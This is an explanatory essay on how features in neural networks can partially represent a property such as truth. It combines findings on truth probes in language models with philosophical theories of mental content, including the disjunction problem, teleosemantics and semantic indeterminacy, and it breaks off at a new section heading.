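# Partial representation in neural networks: whether a feature can be about a property without representing it in full generality

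## What does it mean for part of a neural network to be about a property?

In research on artificial neural networks, a *feature* is a pattern inside a network that varies with some property of the input. The pattern is usually a direction in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers have reported features for curves in images, positive sentiment in text and the truth of statements, and they commonly say that a network *represents* these properties. *Partial representation* covers the many cases in which that description seems roughly but not wholly right. A feature may match the property on only some inputs, match several properties equally well, or belong to a system with little understanding of the property. Experiments alone cannot settle how to describe these cases, because the description also depends on what makes any physical state, in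 a brain or a machine, be about one thing and not another. Philosophers of mind have debated that question for decades.

Truth is the best-studied example. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta with 32 layers, short statements about cities, such as "The city of Paris is in France". Half were true and half false. They used the activations at each layer to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts whether a statement is true. By layer 4, the probe was almost perfect on city statements outside its training set. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes at layers 4 to 10 scored false statements above true ones almost without exception. Probes in the middle layers worked on negated statements but still did badly on statements that require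 counting, such as one that says exactly two cities on a list of five (Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund) are German.

The early-layer feature may be about truth and go wrong when a sentence contains "not". In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023), who built the city statements, describe another candidate, "close association", in the sense in which Beijing goes with China. Among city statements without "not", the true ones pair a city with the country it goes with, and the false ones do not. Adding "not" reverses this relation. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, though Paris and France are still closely associated. A feature for close association would therefore produce the reversal that Poulis and colleagues observed. The scores are the same on both readings, but the feature is wrong about nearly every negated statement if it is about truth and makes no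 mistakes if it is about close association.

Vocabulary alone does not explain such results. To check earlier truth probes, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used a classifier that sees only the wording of each statement, not the model's activations, and it scored close to chance on most of the truth datasets. Truth probes can also work outside their training set. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that, in capable models, probes trained on simple statements carried over well to logically transformed statements and to question answering. But the same paper warns that such probes may measure something other than truth, and this remains possible even when they generalize widely.

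### From text to a score

A language model computes with numbers, so its software first splits the text into *tokens* (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Every layer then computes an update for each token, drawing on the tokens before it, and adds the update to that token's list. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*; *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes it as accumulating the contributions of the layers' parts. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. Each list has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Poulis and colleagues used the list for the full stop that ends each statement, because that is the only token in the statement where the model can draw on the whole sentence.

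Two numbers specify a point on graph paper, and a list of 4,096 numbers specifies a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A *direction* is an arrow in that space. Moving along it changes many of the numbers at once, in fixed proportions. Much current work assumes that networks encode properties as directions. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) adopts this assumption and gives each feature its own direction and, for any given input, a single number that measures how strongly the feature is present.

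A linear probe turns an activation into a score:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. In two dimensions, suppose training has produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. An activation of (3, 1) scores 2×3 − 1×1 − 1 = 4, and an activation of (0, 2) scores 2×0 − 1×2 − 1 = −3. The probe labels positive scores "true" and negative ones "false". The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the scores to probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.05. Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the labels of the training statements as well as possible. Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 city statements and held back 478 for testing. They dropped b and subtracted the average training activation from every x, which amounts to fixing b in advance, and they called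 w the *truth direction* of the layer.

Calling this a "truth direction" goes slightly beyond the evidence. The weights give a direction that sorts the training statements well, but the network may encode truth along a different one. Marks and Tegmark describe a case where the statements also vary in a second property, whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression, the usual training method, then tilts w away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the second property. They recommend a simpler choice, the direction from the average activation of the false statements to the average activation of the true ones. Two sensible methods can therefore find different "truth directions" in the same data.

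Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. For example, if two new true statements score 4 and 1 and two new false ones score −3 and 2, three of the four true–false pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement scores above every true one. The AUROC in the early layers was roughly 0 on negated statements, so flipping the sign of w would make the probe nearly perfect on those statements but useless on the plain ones.

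A probe only reads activations, so researchers use *steering* to test whether a direction matters to the model. They add a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model is running and observe the output. In the example, adding w to the activation (0, 2) gives (2, 1) and raises the probe's score from −3 to 2. The relevant evidence is a change in the model's own output, such as labelling a false statement "TRUE", because the arithmetic guarantees a higher probe score for any nonzero w. Marks and Tegmark obtained effects of this kind in LLaMA-2 models. But a probe can classify accurately even when its direction fails to change behaviour reliably, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list among the field's familiar disappointments.

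### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" can refer to something inside a network or something outside it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* defines features as directions in activation space, while *Putting a Face to Forgetting* defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* finds both usages in one influential paper on image networks, which describes features as "connected by weights" in one passage and refers to the features of dogs in another.

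*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends two long-standing philosophical terms. The *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that represents something. The *content* is what the vehicle represents, and it determines when the vehicle is correct. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the streets is the content. It is safest to use "feature" only for the pattern inside the network, since calling something a feature leaves open whether it represents anything.

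Poulis and colleagues can specify the candidate vehicle for the city probe as a list of 4,096 weights at a known layer, but its content is open to dispute. Williams and colleagues similarly ask whether an animal detector's state represents cats, dogs or cat-shaped things. Theories of content differ over whether the answer depends on what causes the state, how it is used or its history.

"About" has two senses that could be confused here. This section uses the representational sense, which philosophers of mind often call intentionality. A feature that represents truth is about whether a statement is true, whatever the statement's topic, so it ought to behave alike for cities, Spanish vocabulary and sums. Philosophers of language and librarians use *aboutness* to mean the subject matter of a sentence or book. In that sense, "The city of Paris is in France" is about Paris and France, not truth.

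### Carrying information is not yet representing

The rings of a tree carry information about its age, but the tree does not represent its age. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses the rings to illustrate information in the thin sense of lawful covariation, and stresses that a system can have a great deal of such information without having any state that represents. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) says the difference is that a representation can be false, whereas information in this usage is always true. A thermometer has the function of showing the temperature, so it can show the wrong one. A rock also carries information about what has happened to it, but it has no such function and cannot get anything wrong.

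Mutual information makes the thin notion exact. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the standard formula:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, a measure of how uncertain its value is, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the value of Y is known. If half of a set of statements are true, their truth has an entropy of one bit. Suppose an idealised version of the early-layer feature has a high score for every true plain statement and a low score for every false one, and the reverse for negated statements. On plain statements, the score removes all uncertainty about truth, so it carries one bit of information. It also carries one bit on negated statements alone, because a low score then always indicates a true statement. If the two sets are mixed in equal numbers, the score carries no information about truth, because a high score comes as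 often from a false negated statement as from a true plain one. The model is the same in all three cases, so how much information a feature carries about truth depends on the *domain*, the set of inputs the claim covers.

The limits of such findings became clear early in probing research. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount how probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and identified many kinds of information in activations, and they urge care about what to conclude from its presence. Joshi and colleagues explicitly distinguish decoding from representation in the case of refusal, where a model declines to answer a request. If activations at a layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable there, but this does not justify saying that the model represents refusal there.

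Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions that a pattern of activations must meet to represent a property. Each condition is relative to a task, which supplies the inputs. One example can illustrate all three. Google's BERT, a model that fills in missing words, receives "The man with the children ___ at us" and has to choose between "waves" and "wave". Here the conditions test whether BERT's activations represent the number, singular or plural, of the nouns.

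- **Information.** The pattern must carry information about the property. If a probe can tell from the activations that "man" is singular and "children" plural, and can do so across many sentences, the condition holds. The probe's average error limits how much uncertainty can remain, so a good probe guarantees a minimum of mutual information.
- **Use.** The system must use that information to perform the task. BERT correctly prefers "waves". Suppose that an experimenter edits the activation to remove the information about number and leaves everything else in place. If BERT now finds the two verbs about equally probable, it had been using the information.
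- **Possible misrepresentation.** It must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to get the property wrong. Imagine that BERT chooses "wave". If an edit that makes the later layers treat "man" as singular, and changes nothing else, restores "waves", then the original activation misrepresented the number.

The edits are difficult because the same activation may carry information about both the number of the nouns and the grammatical structure of the sentence. An edit that scrambles the structure would also spoil the choice of verb, and the experimenter would then attribute to number an effect caused by the change in grammar. Harding therefore asks for controls on other properties in both tests.

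Misrepresentation also differs from a lack of information. If the activations carried no information about number on any input, none of them could count as a mistake. An activation misrepresents number when the pattern as a whole carries that information but this instance of it causes the rest of the system to make an error.

Yetman accepts something close to the conditions of information and use but leaves out misrepresentation. If a map of Toronto gets the highways right and everything else wrong, a driver who stays on the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map, so an error in a representation need not cause a failure in behaviour. Yetman also objects to tying representation to a task, because a map of Toronto should help explain a trip between any two points in the city, not just one from Union Station to the Eaton Centre.

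The highway map shows that accuracy and success can diverge, but it seems weaker as an objection to the misrepresentation condition. Harding requires only that error be possible, and anyone who calls the map wrong about the side streets is already treating it as a map of those streets, which supplies the standard of correctness that the condition demands. The complaint about tasks is more serious, because "represents truth" and "represents truth for this task" are different claims about a feature that works in one setting and fails in the next.

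By Harding's conditions, the early-layer city feature is at best a candidate representation. It clearly meets the information condition on plain statements. Poulis and colleagues did not study the model's outputs, so we don't know whether the model uses the feature. Whether the reversed scores are misrepresentations depends on what the feature is about, which is the question we are trying to answer.

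### Three ways to fall short

A representation has *full generality* with respect to a property if it gets the property right, apart from occasional error, for every kind of case to which the property applies. It can fall short in three ways, all of which are called partial representation. It may succeed on only part of the domain, its content may not be settled between several candidates, or the system that has it may have a poor grasp of the property. These are distinct problems, but they are easy to confuse because real features often have more than one.

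Yetman's highway map falls short only in its domain. It is clearly a map of Toronto, and its owner may know what a side street is, but it gets most of the city wrong. The closest parallel among truth probes is in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), whose probes transferred well between several types of truth but did little better than chance on statements that a model makes to please its user. However, we cannot assume that a probe's content is settled, as the map's is.

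A feature's content can be unsettled even without the other shortfalls, as happens when the domain is restricted to plain city statements. The early-layer feature succeeds almost completely on these, and the model as a whole does not seem to lack the means to deal with truth in simple sentences, since its middle layers contain a direction that handles "not". But the plain statements can't settle whether the feature is about truth or close association, because the two are *coincident properties*, meaning different properties that agree on all the cases tested. The feature could also be about likelihood. Marks and Tegmark report that the log probability a large LLaMA-2 model assigns to a statement correlates with truth at 0.85 on the plain city statements and at −0.63 on the negated ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) similarly acknowledges that its truth probes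 may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

Grasp can also be poor when the answers are correct and their content is settled. A clerk might write "prime" beside a number whenever a light comes on, where the light belongs to a machine that reliably tests whether numbers are prime. Every entry is correct, for any number anyone submits, and "prime" on the form means what it means in arithmetic, but the clerk could not say what a prime number is. Philosophers disagree about how much understanding a representation requires, and some would say that the clerk only passes on a word and does not represent primeness. Grasp matters in practice because it affects what we can expect in new cases. In Yetman's example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has only right answers but doesn't help with 13 × 12.

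In experiments, it can be hard to tell which shortfall a feature has. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) describes an internal structure that varies with whether a statement is coherent. The model often lumped different kinds of incoherence together as paradox, and its errors suggest a response to something broad, such as resistance to any ordinary reading. These errors could mean that the feature's content is unsettled between impossibility and oddness. They would also fit a feature that is determinately about oddness, in a model with a weak grasp of what makes a thing impossible.

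The hardest problem is that the same shortfall in what a feature represents can be described as a different shortfall, or as none at all. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) imagines a three-year-old who succeeds at a game of judging whether two shapes are the same and whether two faces have the same expression. The experimenters then replace the faces with arrows that point up or down. The paper concludes that if she fails, the state inside her that seemed to represent sameness represents, at best, sameness "within some limited domain".

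That verdict narrows the content to the cases the child gets right. This is reasonable for the child, but if we did it every time, no state could ever be in error, because we could always say that it was about something narrower and correct about that. By Harding's third condition, such a state would not represent anything. If, on the other hand, failures never counted against the wider content, a feature that matched truth on a single template could count as being about truth, even if it reversed on negated statements. When a feature tracks a property in one domain but not in another, we need a reason to say that it is about that property and mistaken, about a narrower property and correct, or about neither in particular. We can't get that reason from the scores, because they are the same in all three cases.

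## If a state responds to only some instances, why is it about the property and not about something narrower?

Someone looks out of a window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. Suppose this involves the same brain state that horses cause by day. If a state is about whatever it correlates with, this one is about "a horse, or a cow at night". The cow outside fits that description, so on this view the state is correct and the person has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because the "or" makes the error count as correct. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor made the problem famous. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for researchers who study the insides of neural networks, explains it with the example of the horse and the cow.

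The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) traces the problem to the simplest causal theory of content, on which a state represents horses if and only if horses are its only cause. If a cow also causes the state, its content includes cows, so every case that should be an error counts as correct.

A state that responds to too little raises the same problem as one that responds to too much. If a state occurs for horses in daylight but never for horses at night, a correlation theory gives it the content "horse in daylight", so its absence at night is not an error. The early-layer city feature responds both to too much and to too little, since it scores false negated statements high and true negated ones low. A correlation theory gives it the content "true without 'not', or false with it", and by that standard it is hardly ever wrong. "Close association"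 is a less contrived description of the same set of city statements.

The dialogue also describes how this problem affects interpretability research. Suppose a network that removes noise from images has an activation vector for horses. Given a picture of a cow at night, the vector activates and the network cleans up the picture as if it showed a horse. A researcher looking for a vector that is active if and only if a horse is present will reject this one or conclude that it mixes unrelated concepts, when in fact the network has mistaken the cow for a horse. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that methods based on covariance cannot distinguish a vector that mixes concepts from one that is sometimes active by mistake. They also cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and target properties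 grows with the size of the model. The disjunction problem can therefore arise in more ways in a larger network.

One repair is to count only the causes that operate under good conditions, such as daylight and a short distance. The state is then about horses, even if cows at night also trigger it. Fodor objects that this leaves open what the state means under other conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the objection with dogs and foxes: a state that means "dog" in good light might still mean "dog or fox" in bad light. The same objection applies to partial coverage. Even if we treat plain city statements as the good conditions and grant that the city feature is about truth there, it might not be about truth on negated statements, where a high score could just as well mean "false".

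### Function, dependence and use

Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, started from a strict notion of indication, in which a state indicates a condition when the condition holds and the state, given certain background conditions, makes it certain. Indication in this sense is never false, unlike representation, so Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating.

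A trait can have a biological function that it fails to perform. On the usual account, a trait's function is what its earlier instances did that explains why the trait still exists. Hearts persist because they pumped blood, so pumping is their function and thumping is a by-product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts secreting melatonin as the function of a pineal gland even when the gland is too damaged to secrete any. A feature that responds to only some instances of a property fails less completely than that. If the city feature's function were to indicate truth, that standard would apply to every statement, and the reversed scores would count as poor performance without narrowing the standard.

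But Dretske saw that even if a state represents whatever its function is to indicate, it may still be unclear what that function is. Some ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen contain tiny magnets, which line up with the earth's magnetic field and guide them down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. The bacteria's magnets have then misrepresented if their function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but have worked perfectly if it is to indicate magnetic north. The bacteria find oxygen-free conditions by following magnetic north, so selection favoured indicating both.

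Dretske's solution was to require learning. If a creature can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, its state can't just represent a fixed list of cues. Critics dispute whether this works, and it would imply that innate senses have no determinate content. Still, the idea can be applied to truth features. A feature that depends on a single cue resembles the bacterium's magnet. If further training kept attaching new cues to the same direction, first for negation, then for counting, then for sums, we would have more reason to think the direction is about what those cues have in common.

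Dretske also thought that what a learned state indicates during a training period could fix its content, so that later failures would count as errors. Fodor replied that a fox would also have triggered the state during training if one had come by, so the pupil may have learned "dog or fox". Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach "dog" explains the content of one mind by the content of another, which a theory of content was supposed to avoid. In probing experiments, the researcher who labels statements as true or false is somewhat like the teacher, but the labels train only the probe, not the language model. They give the probe a standard of correctness, but the standard for the feature it reads has to come from something else.

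Fodor's own theory does without functions. It holds that cows cause the horse state only because horses do. If horses stopped causing it, cows would stop as well, but if cows stopped, horses could continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions for this *asymmetric dependence*. Applied to horses, a state X means "horse" if:

1. it is a law that horses cause X;
2. whatever else causes X does so only because horses do, and not the other way round;
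3. the dependence holds at one time, and is not just a matter of which cause came first.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivate at a bell only because food made them salivate earlier, even though salivation does not mean "food". The theory also covers stray causes that are not errors. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" makes people think of dogs without giving them a false belief. It does so only because dogs can cause the same thought. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* use this case to separate the disjunction problem from the problem of error.

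The content of the city feature depends on why false negated statements score high. The early layers may compute whether a statement is true while ignoring the word "not". "The city of Paris is not in France" would then score high only because "The city of Paris is in France" does, and Fodor's theory would favour truth as the content. Alternatively, both scores may come from the association between the two names, in which case neither depends on the other and the content is association. Testing a false sentence that joins associated names without a "not", such as "The country of France is in the city of Paris", might help distinguish the two explanations.

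Fodor's theory has trouble with anything that can produce the state directly. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa pointed out that microelectrodes could set off the horse state in a brain, and would still do so if horses no longer could. Steering likewise produces the state in a network whether or not the statement is true, so the second condition seems to fail for every feature that researchers can steer. The theory also has trouble with kinds that a system cannot tell apart. For example, people once could not distinguish the minerals jadeite and nephrite. If either stopped causing the thought "jade", the other would too, so the dependence runs both ways.

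Ruth Millikan's account focuses on what uses a state. On her view, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer. The consumer survived because it did its job on certain past occasions, and the representation's content is the condition that had to hold on those occasions for the consumer to do that job in its usual way. For example, a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, so the splash means "danger here, now". The splash need not be reliable. Suppose that only 10 of 100 splashes coincide with danger, that each dive uses one unit of energy, and that each escape is worth 50 units. The beavers gain 10 × 50 − 100 × 1 = 400 units overall, so the habit persists even though the other 90 splashes are false alarms.

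This account handles false alarms better than a correlation theory can, but it is less clear about omissions. If beavers have only ever splashed for wolves, it does not clearly settle whether their ancestors benefited because splashes went with danger or because they went with wolves. In a language model, the early layers would be the producer and the later layers the consumer. The content of the city feature would then depend on whether its correspondence with truth or with association explains how the later layers have made good use of it.

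A commenter on the misrepresentation dialogue rejects the appeal to functions and uses predictions to identify errors instead. On this view, a "horse" neuron's response to a cow at night is a mistake if and only if it leads the observer to predict badly. If the observer thinks a torch is equally likely to reveal brown fur or black-and-white spots, then "horse or cow at night" describes the neuron's meaning well. If the observer confidently expects a horse, the response was a mistake.

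This proposal is attractive partly because it does not depend on a state's history. Standard teleological theories imply that Swampman, an exact physical double of a person that arises by accident in a swamp, has no thoughts about anything, because selection never gave its states a function. Most people find that hard to accept. Judging a state by the predictions it leads to avoids this problem, and researchers can measure those predictions. For example, a model might assign a low score to "The city of Paris is not in Australia." If the score causes the rest of the model to treat the statement as false, the score is an error about truth. If later layers combine the score with the presence of "not" and reach the right answer, they are using the score as a measure of association, and the score is correct.

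But a prediction also has content, which something has to fix. In a language model, the obvious place for that explanation to stop is the output, a set of probabilities for the next token. The output is judged by how well it predicts text, so a model that continues a flat-earth pamphlet with "the earth is flat" has predicted well, although the sentence is false. David Papineau's theory of belief has a related difficulty. It holds that a belief is true under the condition that guarantees the success of actions based on it. But people act on many beliefs at once, so a failed action does not show which belief was false. Similarly, a bad output from a network depends on many features, so it does not show which one was wrong.

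### What if selection worked on a narrow range?

A state can have the function of responding to every instance of a property even if it responds to only some. But if selection worked on only a few kinds of instance, the function may be narrow too. Fodor's example is the frog, which snaps at small, dark, moving things and usually gets a fly. Suppose that the small, dark, moving things in the frog's surroundings are exactly the flies. Then snapping at flies kept frogs alive exactly as often as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so it seems that we could describe the function either way.

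Two leading theories give definite but incompatible answers. Karen Neander argued that selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that the frog's visual system never had. The system responds to size, darkness and movement but cannot respond to nutrition, so on her account its state means "small, dark, moving thing". On Millikan's account, the state means "frog food" because snapping was useful when it caught food. A frog that swallows an air-gun pellet has therefore made an error according to Millikan's theory, but not according to Neander's.

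Neander's theory is about sensory states, but its principle extends naturally to the city feature. If the early layers cannot combine "not" with the rest of the sentence, training cannot have favoured them for doing so, and the narrower content seems right. Millikan's approach allows the content to be truth if truth is what made the feature useful to the later layers.

Millikan's approach can also produce contents that seem too remote. Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, creatures that were colour-blind until a mutation produced a brain state that responds to red. The kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory the state means something like "fewer snorf this way", even though the kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag.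 Millikan accepts this result. Many others think the state represents red.

The content assigned to a state can also be too specific. An infected fly does a frog no good, so perhaps the frog's visual state means "food that is not infected". Millikan replies that the visual system would need signals that carry this information, and there are none. This reply is weaker for a language model, because a word in the input distinguishes negated statements from plain ones. If training rewarded a feature only on plain statements, its content might be "true and plain".

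*Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024) discusses at length a harder case from Manolo Martínez. A speck flies past too fast for any frog to catch, and the frog's fly-detecting state occurs. We may want to say that this state has content too. But we cannot work out which content from past success, because several rules for matching states to the world agree on every speck that frogs could catch and disagree about this one. Martínez makes the same argument about remote beliefs, such as the belief that there was food in the Pinatubo volcano during its eruption. Truth has many instances of this kind. For example, no training could ever have rewarded a model for correctly judging whether an even number of fish died in the Atlantic on 3 March 1204.

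Bergman suggests appealing to natural similarity. A rule that treats the fast speck like the slow ones continues the old pattern, unlike one that switches at some arbitrary point. Many philosophical problems call for a distinction like this, so Bergman thinks teleological theories may rely on it without having to explain it. This seems fair for the fish, because "true if anyone could check, and otherwise something else" is a contrived property. The appeal to similarity helps much less with the city feature, because the rival content, close association, is a natural property.

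Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, addresses the "breadth-of-application problem", the objection that teleological theories count too many states as representations. This is different from the objection that a state applies to too few things. Tyler Burge had complained that teleological theories find representations in plants and bacteria, where talk of representation explains nothing. Burge's own account of perception requires *constancy mechanisms*, which keep track of one property while the stimulation varies, as when a person walks away and looks no smaller. Schulte solves the problem by adding a similar requirement to a teleological theory.

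Constancy would also help with narrow selection, at least by analogy. A state that stays the same while the stimulation changes is hard to describe as being about the stimulation. For truth, the equivalent would be a score that stays the same when a statement's wording changes but its truth does not. The early-layer city feature fails this test when "The city of Paris is in France" becomes "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

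### Leaving the content unsettled

Some philosophers doubt that there is always a single right answer. Hartry Field gave the best-known example in 1973. Newton used the word "mass" for what he took to be one quantity, but relativity has two. A body's rest mass, m, is the same at every speed. Its relativistic mass, m/√(1 − v²/c²), increases with its speed v, where c is the speed of light. Newton held that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass, and that mass does not depend on speed, which is true of rest mass. The two masses differ by only five parts in a billion even at the earth's orbital speed, about 30 kilometres per second, and nothing in Newton's use of the word determined which one it referred to.

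Field concluded that "mass" *partially denoted* both. A sentence that contains the word is true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both. If the readings disagree, it is neither. We could treat the city feature the same way. A high score would be correct on "The city of Paris is in France", where truth and association agree. On "The city of Paris is not in France" they disagree, so a high score would be neither correct nor incorrect.

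Bergman also accepts that content can be unsettled but describes this differently. A theory of content lists the conditions a state must meet to have a given content. If a state meets the conditions for several contents, Bergman calls each of those contents a candidate and the set of them the state's *indeterminacy profile*. The frog's profile includes "there is a speck flitting by" and "there is an insect flitting by", because both were part of the circumstances in which snapping helped frogs survive.

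Bergman argues that even if a state has a profile of several contents, there are limits on what it can mean. He illustrates this with a deliberately crude theory on which a thought is about every fact that helped cause it. On that theory, his thought that his mother is tall would be about her height and also about the Christmas visit that prompted it, but not about Neil Armstrong's being the first man on the moon, because that fact played no part in causing it. The candidate contents in a teleological profile must also be compatible, since they were all true together on the occasions of past success. A profile therefore could not include both "there is an insect" and "there is no insect".

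Each candidate sets its own standard, so a state can be correct in one respect and incorrect in another. A frog that snaps at a pellet is right about the speck and wrong about the insect. The frog's state is better evidence of a speck, but its snapping makes more sense if there is an insect. The city feature seems similar. Its score is better evidence of association, but relying on the score to label statements "TRUE" would make more sense if the statements were true. A high score on "The city of Paris is not in France" would be right about association and wrong about truth, whereas Field's approach would not classify it as right or wrong.

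This fits the experimental results well, but truth belongs in the profile only if it helped to explain why the feature persisted, and the probe's accuracy does not establish that. Bergman also admits that the basic theory allows some candidates that hardly anyone would accept, such as the image on the frog's retina. He thinks this kind of indeterminacy probably does not extend to human beliefs and sentences, whose contents nearly everyone agrees on. It is not obvious whether a language model's internal states are more like beliefs or the frog's fly detector.

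### What does training select for?

Most teleological theorists allow functions to come from learning as well as from evolution, so a trained network could have functions even though it did not evolve. A language model's training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token of existing text, and gradient descent repeatedly adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. In fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate its responses, and further adjustments favour the kinds that score well. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that this training involves enough selection for a teleological theory.

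*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, argues that the states of a language model can be about the world. It sets two conditions. The state must carry information about the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The information may come indirectly, through human writers, just as people learn about quarks from books. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning for factual accuracy, because an answer's accuracy depends on how the world is. More tentatively, they suggest that pre-training may be enough in areas with strict rules. Goldstein and Levinstein describe such a case, a model called Othello-GPT that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists such as "F5 D6 C3", without being given a board or any rules. Probes recovered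 the contents of the 64 squares with an error rate of 1.7%.

If this is right, a feature can be about truth even if it is often wrong. The reversed scores on negated statements would be misrepresentations, provided that fine-tuning kept the feature because it carried information about truth. This would not mean that the model has a concept of truth, and Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) declined to claim that language models have "any conception of truth or falsity". They also suggested that the contents of these states may be partly alien and match no human concept. The city feature might then be about something that overlaps with truth but has no name.

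*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the same kind of theory but reaches a less generous conclusion. It argues that the features of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics, or which words appear together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has been through both stages, a feature that sorts true statements from false ones would on this view be about what people believe. Many people believe, for example, that humans use only ten per cent of their brains. A high score for that statement is a mistake if the feature is about truth, but correct if it is about belief.

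The claim about pre-training is persuasive for the city feature. Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, a talk abstract, proposes to start with Word2Vec, a 2013 algorithm that gives each word a list of numbers. Word2Vec learns these numbers by predicting which words occur near each other, so "Paris" and "France" get related lists because people often write them together. If the early layers of a language model do something similar, the history of the city feature supports association as its content. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives a more general reason for caution, which is that a match between a model's states and the world may be a by-product of a match between those states and something else, such as patterns in text. The states represent the world only if the model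 exploits their match with the world and this explains its success at some task. Williams thinks this is a real possibility even for models that deal only in text.

However, a feature's function can change after it forms. Penguins' flippers evolved from wings but no longer have the function of flight. Similarly, a feature that pre-training produced because it carried information about co-occurrence could acquire a new function in fine-tuning. The disagreement is then about what fine-tuning rewards. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that a language model's only connection to the world is borrowed from human raters. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) locates the difficulty more precisely, in the doubt about whether training gives a model functions that involve the world at all. It does not matter much that the connection runs through other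 people's language, because human reference often does too.

This dispute has the same form as the one about Dretske's bacteria. The bacteria find oxygen-free sediment by following magnetic north, and a model in fine-tuning finds true answers by following what raters accept. As long as the raters are usually right, selecting for answers they accept also selects for true ones. The case that the feature represents what people believe is strongest where people rate answers from their own knowledge. It is much weaker for mathematics and programming, where developers often have a program check the answer, so the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, not on whether anyone believes it. A feature could most plausibly acquire the function of tracking truth in these cases, but they cover only a few kinds of statement, which brings back the problem of narrow selection.

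*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract from the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, proposes that the functions of AI systems come from people's purposes and not from training. If people design, deploy or use a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its *deployment function*, even if it was trained to predict tokens. A part of the system inherits a function from how it contributes to the system's function. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted the concrete to last, so the minerals had the function of forming them. A truth feature could likewise have a function without the system's developers knowing that the feature exists. If its function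 is to carry information about truth and it fails to do so, it misrepresents.

The proposal suits interpretability researchers, who usually want to know how a part of a model contributes to its present use. It also makes the standard as general as the purpose, since someone who wants true answers wants them for negated questions too. But the standard for the whole system does not automatically apply to each part. If the city feature helps the chatbot by measuring association, and other parts deal with "not", then measuring association is its function and its scores on negated statements are correct. A feature's content would also depend on how the model is used. A fact-checker might use a model to find out what is true, while a pollster uses an identical copy to estimate what the public believes. A high score for the claim about ten per cent of the brain could then be an error in the fact-checker's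 copy and correct in the pollster's.

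## Must a system have the concept of a property in order to represent it?

A smoke alarm has the function of responding to smoke, but it can't wonder whether smoke is harmful or recall that there was some yesterday. If a state's function determines what it is about, a state of the alarm can still be about smoke. By that standard, a feature with the function of indicating truth could be about truth, even in a model that can do almost nothing else with truth. Many philosophers accept this for simple states but think belief requires more. On their view, nobody can believe that a statement is true without the concept of truth, and having a concept requires being able to use it in many different thoughts.

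### Recombining thoughts

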